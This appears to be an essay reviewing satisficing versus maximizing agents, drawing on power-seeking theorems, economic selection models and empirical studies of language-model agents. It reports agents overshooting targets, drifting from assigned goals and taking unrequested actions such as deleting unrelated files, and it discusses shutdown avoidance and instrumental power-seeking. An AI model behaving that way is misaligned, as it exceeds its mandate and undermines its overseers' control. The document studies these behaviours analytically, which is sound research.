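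Three assumptions limit what the theorem implies for long tasks. One is that the large set contains copies of the small one; having more options isn't enough. Suppose that Pac-Man can't choose a fruit, but only a gamble with a 70% chance of the cherry and 30% of the apple, or the reverse. Suppose also that the values 10, 9 and 0 can be assigned to the cherry, the apple and dying in any of six orders. A maximizer now chooses to die in four of the six, and so does a satisficer with a level of 8, although there are still two ways to survive. In those four orders one of the fruits is worth 0, so neither gamble averages more than 7, while dying gives a certain 9 or 10.

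The theorem also covers satisficers that pick at random from all the good-enough outcomes. Simon's satisficer instead takes the first one it finds. If it examines nearby options first, it may settle for one of them and never consider the many others that require it to survive for a long time or gather resources. The theorem need not apply to this agent, because the order of search isn't part of expected utility. A designer could use this by having the agent consider small, ordinary plans before ambitious ones.

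The third assumption is about which goals to count. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes an earlier version of the theorem, which applies to maximizers, but the objection also applies to this one because both versions rearrange values in the same way. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't show Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of bad arrangements without making any of them more likely. Similarly, an agent's training may make some orders in the Pac-Man table far more likely than others.

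Thorstad's other main example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep in many different ways. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of values favor going in. Either designers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, in which case we can learn little about what it will choose by counting states.

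This is a strong objection to treating the shares in the theorem as probabilities. Turner had recognized that detailed knowledge of an agent's goals could defeat the result, but thought it risky to rely on that knowledge because designers often fail to foresee what a goal will lead to. Thorstad also points out that wanting to keep options open is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. The more modest conclusion still holds for a satisficer: lowering the aspiration level doesn't by itself make the agent willing to be switched off. A designer who wants that has to give shutdown a good-enough value, and preferably make it one of the first options the agent considers.

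### Where an open-ended goal might come from

Armstrong and Turner both start from an agent with a given decision rule and ask what it would do. A LessWrong post from February 2026 instead discusses how AI models could come to have open-ended goals. Its author thought such goals could come from training on open-ended tasks, or from a reward that keeps accumulating, with no final reward and no penalty for taking longer. Training on a bounded task might also produce a model whose unbounded goal happened to make it do well on that task, but the author considered this very unlikely, because the goal would have to work better than simpler habits and survive any penalty for wasted effort.

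The author rejected two other explanations. Subgoals such as gathering resources shouldn't outlast the goal they serve, because an agent that has finished no longer has any use for them. A model could in theory keep checking whether it had finished, but the author saw current models as satisficers that don't try to remove every doubt.

Others disagreed. One critic argued that goals such as being helpful have no natural end, so a model may never treat them as finished. The author answered that developers already train models to be helpful, and these models stop without difficulty. The critic suspected that they stop mainly because they lose track of long tasks, and predicted that a more capable model with the same values would behave like a maximizer.

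Nobody in the exchange had evidence to show whether a model stops because it has enough or because it can't continue, since its behavior looks the same in both cases. To find out, one would need to give a model a clear target and the ability to go well beyond it, then see whether it stops.

Another commenter expected people to ask for open-ended action directly, by telling an AI system to make the world much better. A system that did this competently would have an ambitious goal without having rewritten itself. This route seems more likely than Armstrong's because the system needs no unusual ability. An aspiration level or a ceiling would not help if the user removed it in the request.

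## Does competition eliminate satisficers?

A satisficer that never changes its decision rule can still disappear if rivals take its customers. People who expect this to happen often run together three different claims:

- Competition removes agents that run out of resources.
- Competition removes every agent that doesn't maximize.
- Competition pushes agents to raise their own targets, even if it removes none of them.

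A firm that runs out of money has to close, but the survivors may not be maximizers, and competitive pressure may not have changed what they aim for.

### Two versions of the selection argument

Alchian (1950) compared markets to natural selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. A firm can't know which action will earn the most, because every action has a range of possible results. But firms that make money stay in business and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had gasoline stations. Before long, the only travelers still driving would be those who had happened to pick that road.

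In Alchian's version of the argument, a firm survives by making a positive profit, even if it isn't the highest possible one. He compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. A satisficer therefore survives as long as it covers its costs, and how hard that is depends on its actual rivals. He also thought that in a changing environment a firm can only tell tolerable results from intolerable ones, which is close to Simon's two-valued pay-off.

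Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a business prospers and grows when its behavior is consistent with maximizing its returns. Otherwise it tends to lose resources and survives only if outsiders keep adding more (quoted in Dutta and Radner, 1999, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*). If so, economists could treat the surviving firms as if they maximized returns, even if none of them did the calculations.

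Friedman's version follows from Alchian's only if there are maximizers in the market and they do well enough to push everyone else into losses. Alchian also warned against reading too much into long survival, since it can come from luck alone. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

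### When the market ends up where maximizers would take it

Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, modeled an industry of firms that look for a better way of operating only when their results fall short. Suppose there are two production methods, one costing 10 per unit and the other 8, and the product sells for 12. Every firm makes money, so none searches. But profitable firms expand, which lowers the price. Once it drops below 10, firms with the expensive method lose money and start searching, and some find the cheaper method. Expansion continues until the price reaches 8. The market then looks as if every firm had chosen the cheapest method, although no firm ever compared the two.

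This outcome requires that profits lead to expansion, that a search has some chance of finding the best method, and that someone tries that method. If every firm uses the expensive method and the price settles at 10, they all break even and none has a reason to search. The "innovating remnant" in Winter's title consists of firms that keep trying new things while the others are content. One such firm can be enough if it can expand, because its growth pushes the price below 10.

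One method also has to remain the best as conditions change. Blume and Easley note in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that Winter's later work with Richard Nelson assumed fixed prices and a technology available to all firms, which guarantees that one kind of firm is always the fittest. In the example above, the product's price changes, but a cost of 8 is better than a cost of 10 at any price.

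The fact that the firms are satisficers may not matter to an economist predicting the price, but it matters for predicting what a single firm will do next, because a firm that breaks even will still not try a better method.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices respond to what firms do. Each firm pays for its inputs out of earnings it has kept from the previous period. They found that a profit maximizer drives out a less profitable firm if it consistently earns a higher return and the two owners are equally patient. Patience matters because an impatient owner takes more money out. In their model, each firm's fate depends on the owner's discount factor multiplied by the return on an extra unit invested:

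| Firm | Return per period | Owner's discount factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.990 |
| Firm that settles for less | 6% | 0.95 | 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007 |

The less profitable firm has the higher product, so it gradually drives out the maximizer.

Even when only maximizers survive, the market may not settle at the outcome Friedman's argument implies. Firms' growth changes prices, and the new prices change which firms are most profitable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, the economy cycles endlessly. Adding investors doesn't reliably help, because investors with mistaken expectations can keep funding firms that don't maximize, and may even grow richer doing so.

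The case against satisficers is stronger in financial markets, where the outcome depends on how fast each trader's wealth grows. In models that Blume and Easley review, a trader whose rule gives the fastest expected growth in its share of wealth eventually owns everything, provided that no other trader's rule is as good. For example, a gambler who can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that wins 60% of the time gets the fastest long-run growth, about 2% per bet, by staking 20% of their money each time. A second gambler who settles for staking 10% grows at about 1.5%. After 1,000 bets, the second gambler is typically more than three million times richer than at the start, but if the two began with equal wealth, the second now has less than 1% of their combined wealth.

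Whether competition eliminates a satisficing gambler depends on whether survival requires having enough money or keeping one's share of the total. Maximizing the wrong quantity is worse than satisficing. A gambler who maximizes expected money stakes everything on each bet and has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

Winter (2008), in *Competition and Selection*, describes a class of theorems whose shared conclusion is that firms must maximize to survive, and points out that these theorems depend on strong assumptions. A satisficer is most at risk when the best method is always the same and the most successful firms can grow without limit.

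### Searching only when necessary

Winter's firms affect each other through the price. In *Satisficing*, a lecture from the mid-1970s, Radner asked whether a manager who searches for improvements only some of the time can survive and grow at all.

In Radner's model, performance tends to rise while the manager is searching and to fall otherwise. The manager starts a search when performance has dropped by a set amount since the last one ended, and stops once performance is back at its old level. Suppose that performance starts at 100, falls by 1 a month without a search, and rises by 3 a month during one. The manager waits until it reaches 90, and the search then takes it to 93, 96, 99 and 102. The next search starts at 92 and ends at 104. Each cycle takes 14 months, four of them spent searching, so

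long-run growth = (4/14 × 3) − (10/14 × 1) = 1/7 per month

The manager only tries to get back to a level already reached, and performance grows because the searches overshoot it. If searching added 2 a month instead of 3, each search would end at exactly 100 and performance would never grow.

When results are random, this growth rate determines whether a firm can survive. Radner counted a firm as surviving if its performance always stays above zero. With zero growth, the firm is certain to fail, but with positive growth, its chance of failure shrinks exponentially as its starting level of performance rises.

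The aspiration level in the example keeps rising, but the manager still spends only four months in fourteen searching and so has not become a maximizer.

Radner also considered a manager with several activities who can improve only one at a time. A common habit, which he called "putting out fires", is to work on whichever activity is doing worst. If each activity gains 3 a month with the manager's attention and loses 1 without it, it needs a quarter of the manager's time to stay level. With three activities, the manager has a quarter of the time to spare, and all three grow by 1/3 a month in the long run. With four there is no growth, and with five they all decline.

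Radner reported that if any way of dividing attention gives the firm a chance of surviving forever, putting out fires does too. This doesn't show that putting out fires gives the best chance of survival, and the model includes no competing firms. If competitors' progress raised the performance a firm needs by 0.2 a month, the firm in the earlier example, whose performance grows by only about 0.14 a month, would eventually fail. It would have to search more often to survive, so this kind of competition does put pressure on the firm to change its targets.

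### Why maximizing dividends ends in ruin

Dutta and Radner showed that maximizing can itself be fatal. Their firms earn an uncertain income and fail when their cash runs out. If a firm pays its owners a constant dividend that is smaller than its average earnings, then

chance of ever failing = exp(−2 × (average earnings − dividend) × starting cash / variance of earnings)

Suppose a firm's cash grows by an average of 1 per period, with a standard deviation of 3 (a variance of 9). If the firm starts with 10 and pays out nothing, it fails with probability exp(−20/9), or about 11%. The risk is greatest early on, because a firm that survives for long has usually built up a large reserve.

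A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends never builds up such a reserve. Money paid out now is worth more than the same amount later, so above some level, extra cash is worth more to the owners than to the firm. The best policy is to pay out nothing below that level and everything above it. But the firm's cash can then never exceed a fixed amount, and sooner or later it will have a run of losses long enough to use it all up. If future dividends lose 5% of their value per period, the policies compare as follows:

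| Dividend policy | Chance of never failing | Expected value of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 0 |
| 0.5 per period | 67% | 8.3 |
| 0.9 per period | 20% | 12.4 |
| Everything above 12 (the maximum) | 0% | 18.0 |

The maximizer lasts about 48 periods on average. More patient owners would keep a larger reserve. At a discount rate of 1% per period, the best reserve level is about 26 and the firm lasts about 1,400 periods on average, though it is still certain to fail.

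The limit on cash causes the failure, so it would ruin a satisficer too. An agent that regards a reserve of 12 as enough and gives away the rest has the same prospects as the maximizer in the table. A higher limit helps a great deal, since a firm that lets its reserve rise to 50 lasts about 268,000 periods on average. But a firm in this model has a chance of lasting forever only if it lets its cash grow without limit. Selection for survival therefore favors accumulating resources, which isn't what people usually mean by being content with enough.

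Competition may also favor a different kind of maximizer, one that maximizes its chance of survival. A firm does this by paying out nothing and always choosing the project with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. Dutta and Radner took no position on what motivates the firms that survive.

A firm that doesn't maximize dividends can still find investors if its dividends are worth more than they put in and they can't do better elsewhere. In the example, nobody would put 10 into a firm whose dividends are worth 8.3, but a firm that pays 0.9 per period offers dividends worth 12.4 for the same 10. Dutta and Radner proved that such firms get funding as long as the most productive firms earn more than the market requires. Friedman's argument holds if anyone can copy the best firm immediately and without limit, because investors then have no reason to accept less than the maximum.

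If new firms keep arriving and some of them can survive forever, the share of dividend maximizers among all firms falls towards zero, but this can take a very long time. Suppose that 95 maximizers like the one in the table and five firms that pay 0.9 arrive each period, and that on average one of the five survives forever. About 4,500 maximizers are then in business at any time, so the permanent survivors need about 4,500 periods to outnumber them. With a discount rate of 5%, a period is probably about a year.

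The model also leaves out competition for customers, and takeovers, which might remove managers who hoard cash. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which firms that aim for survival come to make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

### When one firm's profit depends on another's

When two sellers in the same market can hurt each other, the most profitable choice may not be the one that beats the rival. Suppose neither seller has any costs and the price is 24 minus their total output. If each sells 8 units, the price is 8 and each earns 64, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. But if one seller raises its output to 12, the price falls to 4, and that seller earns 48, which is less than before but more than the other's 32.

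A firm with market power may improve its chances relative to its rivals by giving up some profit, if doing so hurts them more than itself. Schaffer calls this behavior "spiteful" in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*. Friedman's conjecture is therefore not true in general, but the example doesn't show that satisficers survive, since a satisficer could just as easily be the firm that is hurt.

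If both sellers copy whichever earned more, they keep increasing output until each sells 12 and the price is zero. Fernando Vega-Redondo found this kind of result in 1997 for firms that imitate each other within a single market.

*Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) reached the opposite conclusion by having firms compare themselves with the whole economy. The model economy has many separate markets with two firms each. In the long run, the capital market requires every firm to aim for at least the average profit. A firm that reaches its target keeps its strategy, and one that falls short tries another.

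Suppose each market has two firms, which earn 2 each if both hold back output (collude) and 1 each if both compete. If only one competes, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. At first, firms collude in 10% of markets and compete in the rest. The average profit is 1.1, so firms that earn 1 are below average and dissatisfied. If they choose their next strategy at random, a quarter of their markets become collusive, which raises the collusive share to 32.5%. Colluding firms never switch, because their profit of 2 is never below the average. The share rises to 38% and then 45% over the next two periods, and eventually approaches 100%. Firms can reach this outcome without an agreement, and without even knowing that they have a competitor.

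This result depends on satisficing. Each colluding firm could earn 3 by competing against its partner, but it doesn't look for a better option because 2 is enough. Two firms that each maximized their immediate profit would earn only 1 each. Dixon also simulated markets like the one with the two sellers, giving each firm 21 possible output levels. Average profit rose to the collusive level, with some large drops along the way. At that level, each of the two sellers would sell 6 units and earn 72 instead of 64.

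Dixon proved the result for a wide class of markets, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Dissatisfied firms must have some chance of trying every strategy. If they only ever choose the best reply to their rival, collusion can't spread.
- Targets must not rise above the collusive profit. If each firm wanted the most that any firm had ever earned, none would stay satisfied.
- Two firms must do at least as well together by colluding equally as in any other way. If a firm that competes against a colluding one earned 6 instead of 3, then with random choices only about an eighth of markets would be collusive at any time, and firms would keep switching.
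- The firms must be alike. A less efficient firm needs a lower target, or it will never be satisfied.

The model also doesn't test whether these satisficers could withstand a firm that follows a different rule. Suppose one firm always competes. Its rival earns 0 or 1, so it is never satisfied and keeps choosing at random. The firm that always competes therefore earns 3 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 2, the same as the colluding firms earn. If competing against a colluding firm paid 3.5, it would average 2.25 and earn more than the colluding firms. Dixon's result shows how shared targets affect satisficers, but it doesn't show that satisficers would survive against other kinds of firms.

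Dixon notes that the mathematics stays the same if a dissatisfied firm goes bankrupt and a new one takes its place. An observer who sees only the strategies in each market therefore can't tell whether firms changed their behavior or new firms replaced them.

In *Evolving aspirations and cooperation* (1998), Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues studied two players who meet repeatedly, each with an aspiration level that moves with the payoffs that player has received. Suppose they face the payoffs from Dixon's example and have cooperated for a long time, so both levels are near 2. One player then competes and earns 3, while the other earns nothing. If the other player responds by competing too, both earn 1. While their levels are still near 2, neither is satisfied, so they keep trying other actions and may return to cooperation. If their levels had quickly dropped to 1, they would have settled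 for competing. According to Dixon, the model has several possible long-run outcomes, which generally include cooperative ones, so moving aspirations can support cooperation but don't guarantee it.

### Satisficing sellers in the laboratory

Berninghaus and colleagues ran a sales-competition experiment in the same kind of two-seller market. Most sellers kept satisficing after the software stopped requiring it, and their profit targets soon leveled off. This is some evidence that competition doesn't quickly push people to raise their targets as high as they can. But Dixon's mechanism had little chance to work, because sellers faced a new rival each period and were under no capital-market pressure to earn average profits.

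The experiment can't show whether satisficers would survive, because it followed a fixed group of sellers instead of letting the more profitable ones expand and the others go out of business. An experiment on selection would have to allow such growth and failure over many periods, and start with enough maximizers that selection could favor them.

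## Do language-model agents hold bounded targets over many steps?

Language-model agents might behave differently from the human sellers who kept satisficing, because the agents' targets exist only as text. Such an agent repeatedly reads a description of its situation, writes an action and reads the result. An agent instructed to keep a quantity near 100 reads that instruction together with a growing record of its past actions.

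### Four simple tasks

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep to simple targets over 100 steps. They ran two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten times each through four text simulations. At each step the model received a few numbers, replied with one or two of its own, and got a reward, also as text.

| Task | What a good agent does | What the models did |
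|---|---|---|
| Harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more remain | Harvests steadily at a rate the stock can sustain | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Keep one variable near its target despite random changes | Consumes when the variable is low and waits when it is high | Both largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent variables near their targets | Does the same for each variable | Both tended to push one far above its target |
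| Divide ten units per step between two totals, with diminishing rewards for each | Keeps the totals about equal | Both tended to give everything to one |

Only the second and third tasks have bounded targets. In the last task, more is always better, so the right behavior is a kind of maximizing. The models failed that task by not balancing the two totals.

The bounded tasks test whether a model keeps to a bounded target, not whether it satisfices. The prompts told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", and the reward was highest near the target, so a perfect reward maximizer would also have stayed there.

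### How one variable ran away

In the task with two variables, each target was 100 and supplies were unlimited. The model could raise a variable but not lower it. If one was too high, the model had to wait for random changes of a few units per step to bring it down.

In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables close to their targets for about 40 steps. At step 42, the second variable was already 1 above its target, and the model added 4 more. It kept adding, and the variable ended the run 227 above target.

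The most extreme run went wrong much earlier. By step 30 the second variable was 301 above its target. Over the next five steps the model added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 to it, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time. The excess reached 10,984. Occasionally the model added nothing for one step and then resumed the sequence where it had left off, as in 75, 80, 0, 85.

In the steps that the paper prints from this run, the pauses came whenever the first variable fell below its target. The model added roughly the missing amount to that variable and left the second alone. After step 99, for example, the first variable was 6 short, and the model added exactly 6. It was still controlling one variable well while the other was almost 11,000 too high.

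Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in a blog post on the same experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that some runs succeeded to the end but that a model that had switched into this behavior usually didn't recover. This is partly because of the task, since a model that began correcting at 300 over the target could hardly get back in time, though it could still have stopped adding. In another GPT-4o mini run, the model mostly waited while luck brought the excess down from 48 to 31. It then went back to adding 5 on almost every step and finished 131 too high.

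In the task with ten units to divide at each step, a model can keep correcting an imbalance after the correction is no longer needed. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with totals of 110 and 120. When the first total fell further behind, the model gave it 6, then 7, then 8 of the ten units. After seven steps the totals were 149 and 151, so the model should have gone back to an even split. Instead it gave the first total 9 units for three steps and then all ten for the rest of the run. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154, whereas equal totals would have been 615 each.

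Pihlakas and Kuriakose also tried this task with an added hint that balancing the two totals was beneficial. Performance improved, but failures still occurred. GPT-4o mini once split the units 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, then stayed at 0–10 until the end. They tried the hint only on this task, so it is unclear whether a similar one would help a model with two bounded targets.

### Imitation, maximizing or loss of context

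Language models are good at continuing patterns, and after 15, 20, 25 the obvious next number is 30. Pihlakas and Kuriakose use the term "self-imitation" for a model increasingly basing its actions on its own recent actions instead of its instructions. The printed sequences fit this explanation well. It became their main hypothesis in a later abstract of *BioBlue*, though they say they don't know why the problem appears only with several objectives.

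They also suggest that models default to maximizing when they are unsure, because more is usually better in reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the 11,000 run poorly. The model could have replied with any whole number, so an agent maximizing the amount could have taken a million at the first step. The model also wasn't maximizing its reward, which fell as the excess grew.

Overshooting the target is also weak evidence of maximizing, because the models could only add. An agent that added a random amount between 0 and 6 at every step would end up about 300 over its target without maximizing anything. This could explain the run that ended 227 too high, but not the accelerating one.

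Simple forgetting also seems unlikely to explain the failures, which began long before the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once) was full. The latest message contained everything needed to choose well, and in the 11,000 run the model was still regulating the other variable. Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention the possibility that long repetition shifts a model's internal state in a way that resembles boredom or stress, but they did not measure internal states and advise caution about the comparison.

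They also suspect that developers train models on rewards that add up different goals. If each unit counts the same wherever it goes, a 10–0 split is worth as much as 5–5, so the reward doesn't favor balance. This could explain the results of the task with ten units to divide, but it doesn't explain those of the task with two targets, where supplies were unlimited and neglecting or oversupplying one variable didn't help the other.

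Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposed tests that could help separate the explanations. They include showing the model only the latest state, repeating the instructions regularly, and planting runaway steps in an otherwise good record. Planting a record of taking too little would be useful as well, since imitation and maximizing then point in opposite directions. The explanations predict roughly the following:

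| Change to the task | If the model imitates itself | If it defaults to maximizing | If it loses track of its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only the latest state | Failures mostly stop | Failures continue | Failures mostly stop |
| Repeat the instructions at every step | Failures continue | Failures continue | Failures mostly stop |
| Start from a record of taking too little | It keeps taking too little | It takes too much | It errs in no fixed direction |

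The first test should start with both variables on target. Pihlakas notes that a model that sees a value far out of range might infer that a process is out of control and add to it, even with no earlier record to copy.

These were plans, and the February 2026 revision of the paper still covers only the original two models, which newer ones have long since replaced. No one seems to have rerun the study on current models, and Three Laws, the research group behind it, lists no rerun among its posts up to July 2026.

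The study also doesn't show how common the failures are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose sorted them by hand, printed selected examples and reported no overall rates. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averaging would hide the patterns, because runs fail at different steps and on different variables. That is a good reason not to average the runs, but they could still have counted how many of the ten failed. Most of the work took place during a hackathon of just over a week.

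### Agents with two competing goals

Other researchers have tested imitation and loss of context more directly, though with different goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions gave the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it toward the opposite goal, such as profit, without ever ordering it to switch. They measured how far the agent moved away from its goal:

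goal drift = share of the budget in goal-aligned stocks without pressure − the same share with pressure

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Negative scores count as 0.

Agents told to minimize emissions drifted toward maximizing profit, with drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37 after 30 steps. Agents told to maximize profit drifted further from their goal, with scores of 0.51 to 0.93. The comparison is rough because the messages differed between the two versions. Drift fell sharply in both versions when agents were told that the assigned goal was their one and only goal.

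A second experiment comes closer to a bounded target. Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue profit only until a condition was met, such as the fund's assets passing $5 billion. The agent then had to notice that the condition was met, return to minimizing emissions, and sell its high-emission stocks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly. In 240 runs it never invested new money in the wrong stocks after the switch, even when it had first spent 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly stopped buying the wrong stocks but increasingly failed to sell the ones it already held. The agents were generally worse at undoing old investments than at choosing new ones.

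To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the original instructions doesn't explain much. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of these replies. This points to imitation, but most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

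*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The goal was to maximize profit, but messages pushed for lower emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift.

Menon and colleagues then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. When the fund is fully invested, their score is the share of it held in the wrong stocks, so a model could recover completely by selling those stocks. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did so consistently. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the direction GPT-4o mini had taken. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognized the right goal but had trouble carrying it out.

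They also tested a temporary goal, with low emissions first and profit afterwards. When models took over from GPT-4o mini after a 32-step first phase and ten further steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within the next ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones. In Arike and colleagues' version, the agents kept high-emission stocks instead. Together the two studies suggest that agents drift toward the goal pursued in the record, whether or not it is the more profitable one.

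In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in each model's standing instructions from profit to emissions, then had the model continue from the record of its own earlier actions. GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, but the standard versions of Qwen and Claude kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude switched, so careful reasoning may help a model depart from its earlier behavior.

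Results depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the instructions, and most returned to them after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted from its instructions here, and Menon and colleagues warn that agents that never drift may be harder to correct.

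These results don't show that the models satisfice. An agent that keeps maximizing profit through 30 steps of pressure is holding steadily to a maximizing goal. The bounded part of these experiments is the signal to end the first phase, and the agent then moves on to a second goal instead of stopping.

### What counts as drift toward maximizing

An agent may overshoot its target because it is aiming for more, has taken up another goal, or has made a mistake. Researchers have no agreed way to tell these causes apart. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that the field lacks a general criterion for goal drift and that the proposed measures are still early and unstandardized.

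A reasonable test of satisficing would be whether an agent that has enough of something keeps seeking more of it and chooses effective ways to get it. In the 11,000 run, the agent kept seeking more but did not choose effective ways to get it. A fund manager that switches from pursuing profit to pursuing low emissions under pressure has changed goals. If it was told to maximize profit, it has moved away from maximizing profit.

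Agents sometimes fail to stop because of an error. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes agents that repeat the same loop forever because their software has no effective limit on turns, time or retries. In Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, every model had some runs that collapsed, for example into loops from which it rarely recovered. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, notes that these collapses were not clearly connected to the context window filling up.

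The survey also discusses how agents can lose information in a way that the 100-step tasks were too short to test. When a record gets too long, the software may compress it and drop parts without anyone noticing. If the instruction "stop at 100" is lost, the agent will carry on even though its preferences haven't changed.

An agent that puts all its effort into one objective is not necessarily maximizing. *R³-Bench* (2026) describes an agent with ten actions to use on six programming problems. It used all ten on one easy problem, failed to solve it, and never tried the other five. A better plan would have solved four problems with eight actions. The agent kept fixing the latest error without checking whether to move to another problem.

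### Do agents stop when they have enough?

Several 2026 studies test whether agents stop at the right time, but mostly when the goal is unreachable. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks with a hidden obstacle, such as source files they couldn't edit. When an obstacle required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to recognize this in 98.6% of runs, but still used up their whole budget in 33.5%. A tool for handing the problem to someone else helped, as did a monitor outside the agent.

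*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) likewise found that agents almost never gave up a goal that had become unachievable, although it covered only 50 tasks and ran each configuration once. In Simon's terms, these agents are slow to lower an aspiration they can't meet. The finding is little evidence of what they do after they succeed.

Telling agents when to stop may not be enough. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that kept querying a source they had already judged useless. Giving small models more information changed when they stopped, but they still didn't base the decision on the evidence. One model, when told that it could answer from its own knowledge, often answered before it had seen any real result. None of these models did as well as agents whose software enforced a stopping rule.

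Agents also act when they should do nothing. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents were on average 21 percentage points more accurate on tasks they should carry out than on tasks they should decline. No leading agent got both kinds right more than 60% of the time.

Coding agents also sometimes finish the job and then do more than the user asked. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, looked for unrequested actions such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but took them in 17.1% of cases without that statement. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the study covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, and that an agent which asks before continuing had a much lower rate. Deleting extra files goes beyond the task, but it isn't a search for more of something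 the agent already has enough of. Still, the result suggests that an explicit limit can work, at least while the agent can still read it.

It is also unclear whether language models have aspiration levels in a useful sense. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in a bargaining game where they could accept an offer or reject it for a guaranteed alternative. The lowest acceptable offer should equal that alternative, much as a searcher's reservation value depends on what else is available. Only one model set its threshold at that value. Another accepted every offer, including 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

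Pihlakas and colleagues cite a slot-machine experiment by Seungpil Lee and others in which models went bankrupt much more often when they could set their own target amounts and bets. The models were given control of both at once, so higher targets may not have caused the additional bankruptcies.

Tests with newer models and longer tasks often set no target. In *OutfitterBench* (2026), seven models each ran a simulated business for a season in two worlds. All 14 runs reached the end and ten made a profit, but a fixed rule did better than four of the models in both worlds. The aim was to create as much value as possible, so an agent that stopped at a decent profit would have scored lower.

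None of these studies gives an agent a reachable target, plenty of room to exceed it, and no reward for doing so. A direct test could ask an agent to earn $1,000 in a simulated shop where it could easily earn $10,000. An agent that closes the shop at $1,000 has stopped at its target. One that stops selling but keeps recounting the money for the rest of the simulated year behaves like the capped maximizer in Soares's broom example. One that keeps selling may be trying to earn more or may just be repeating its routine. Giving the shop at $1,000 to a fresh copy of the agent, with the same instructions but no record of past sales, would help distinguish these last two explanations.
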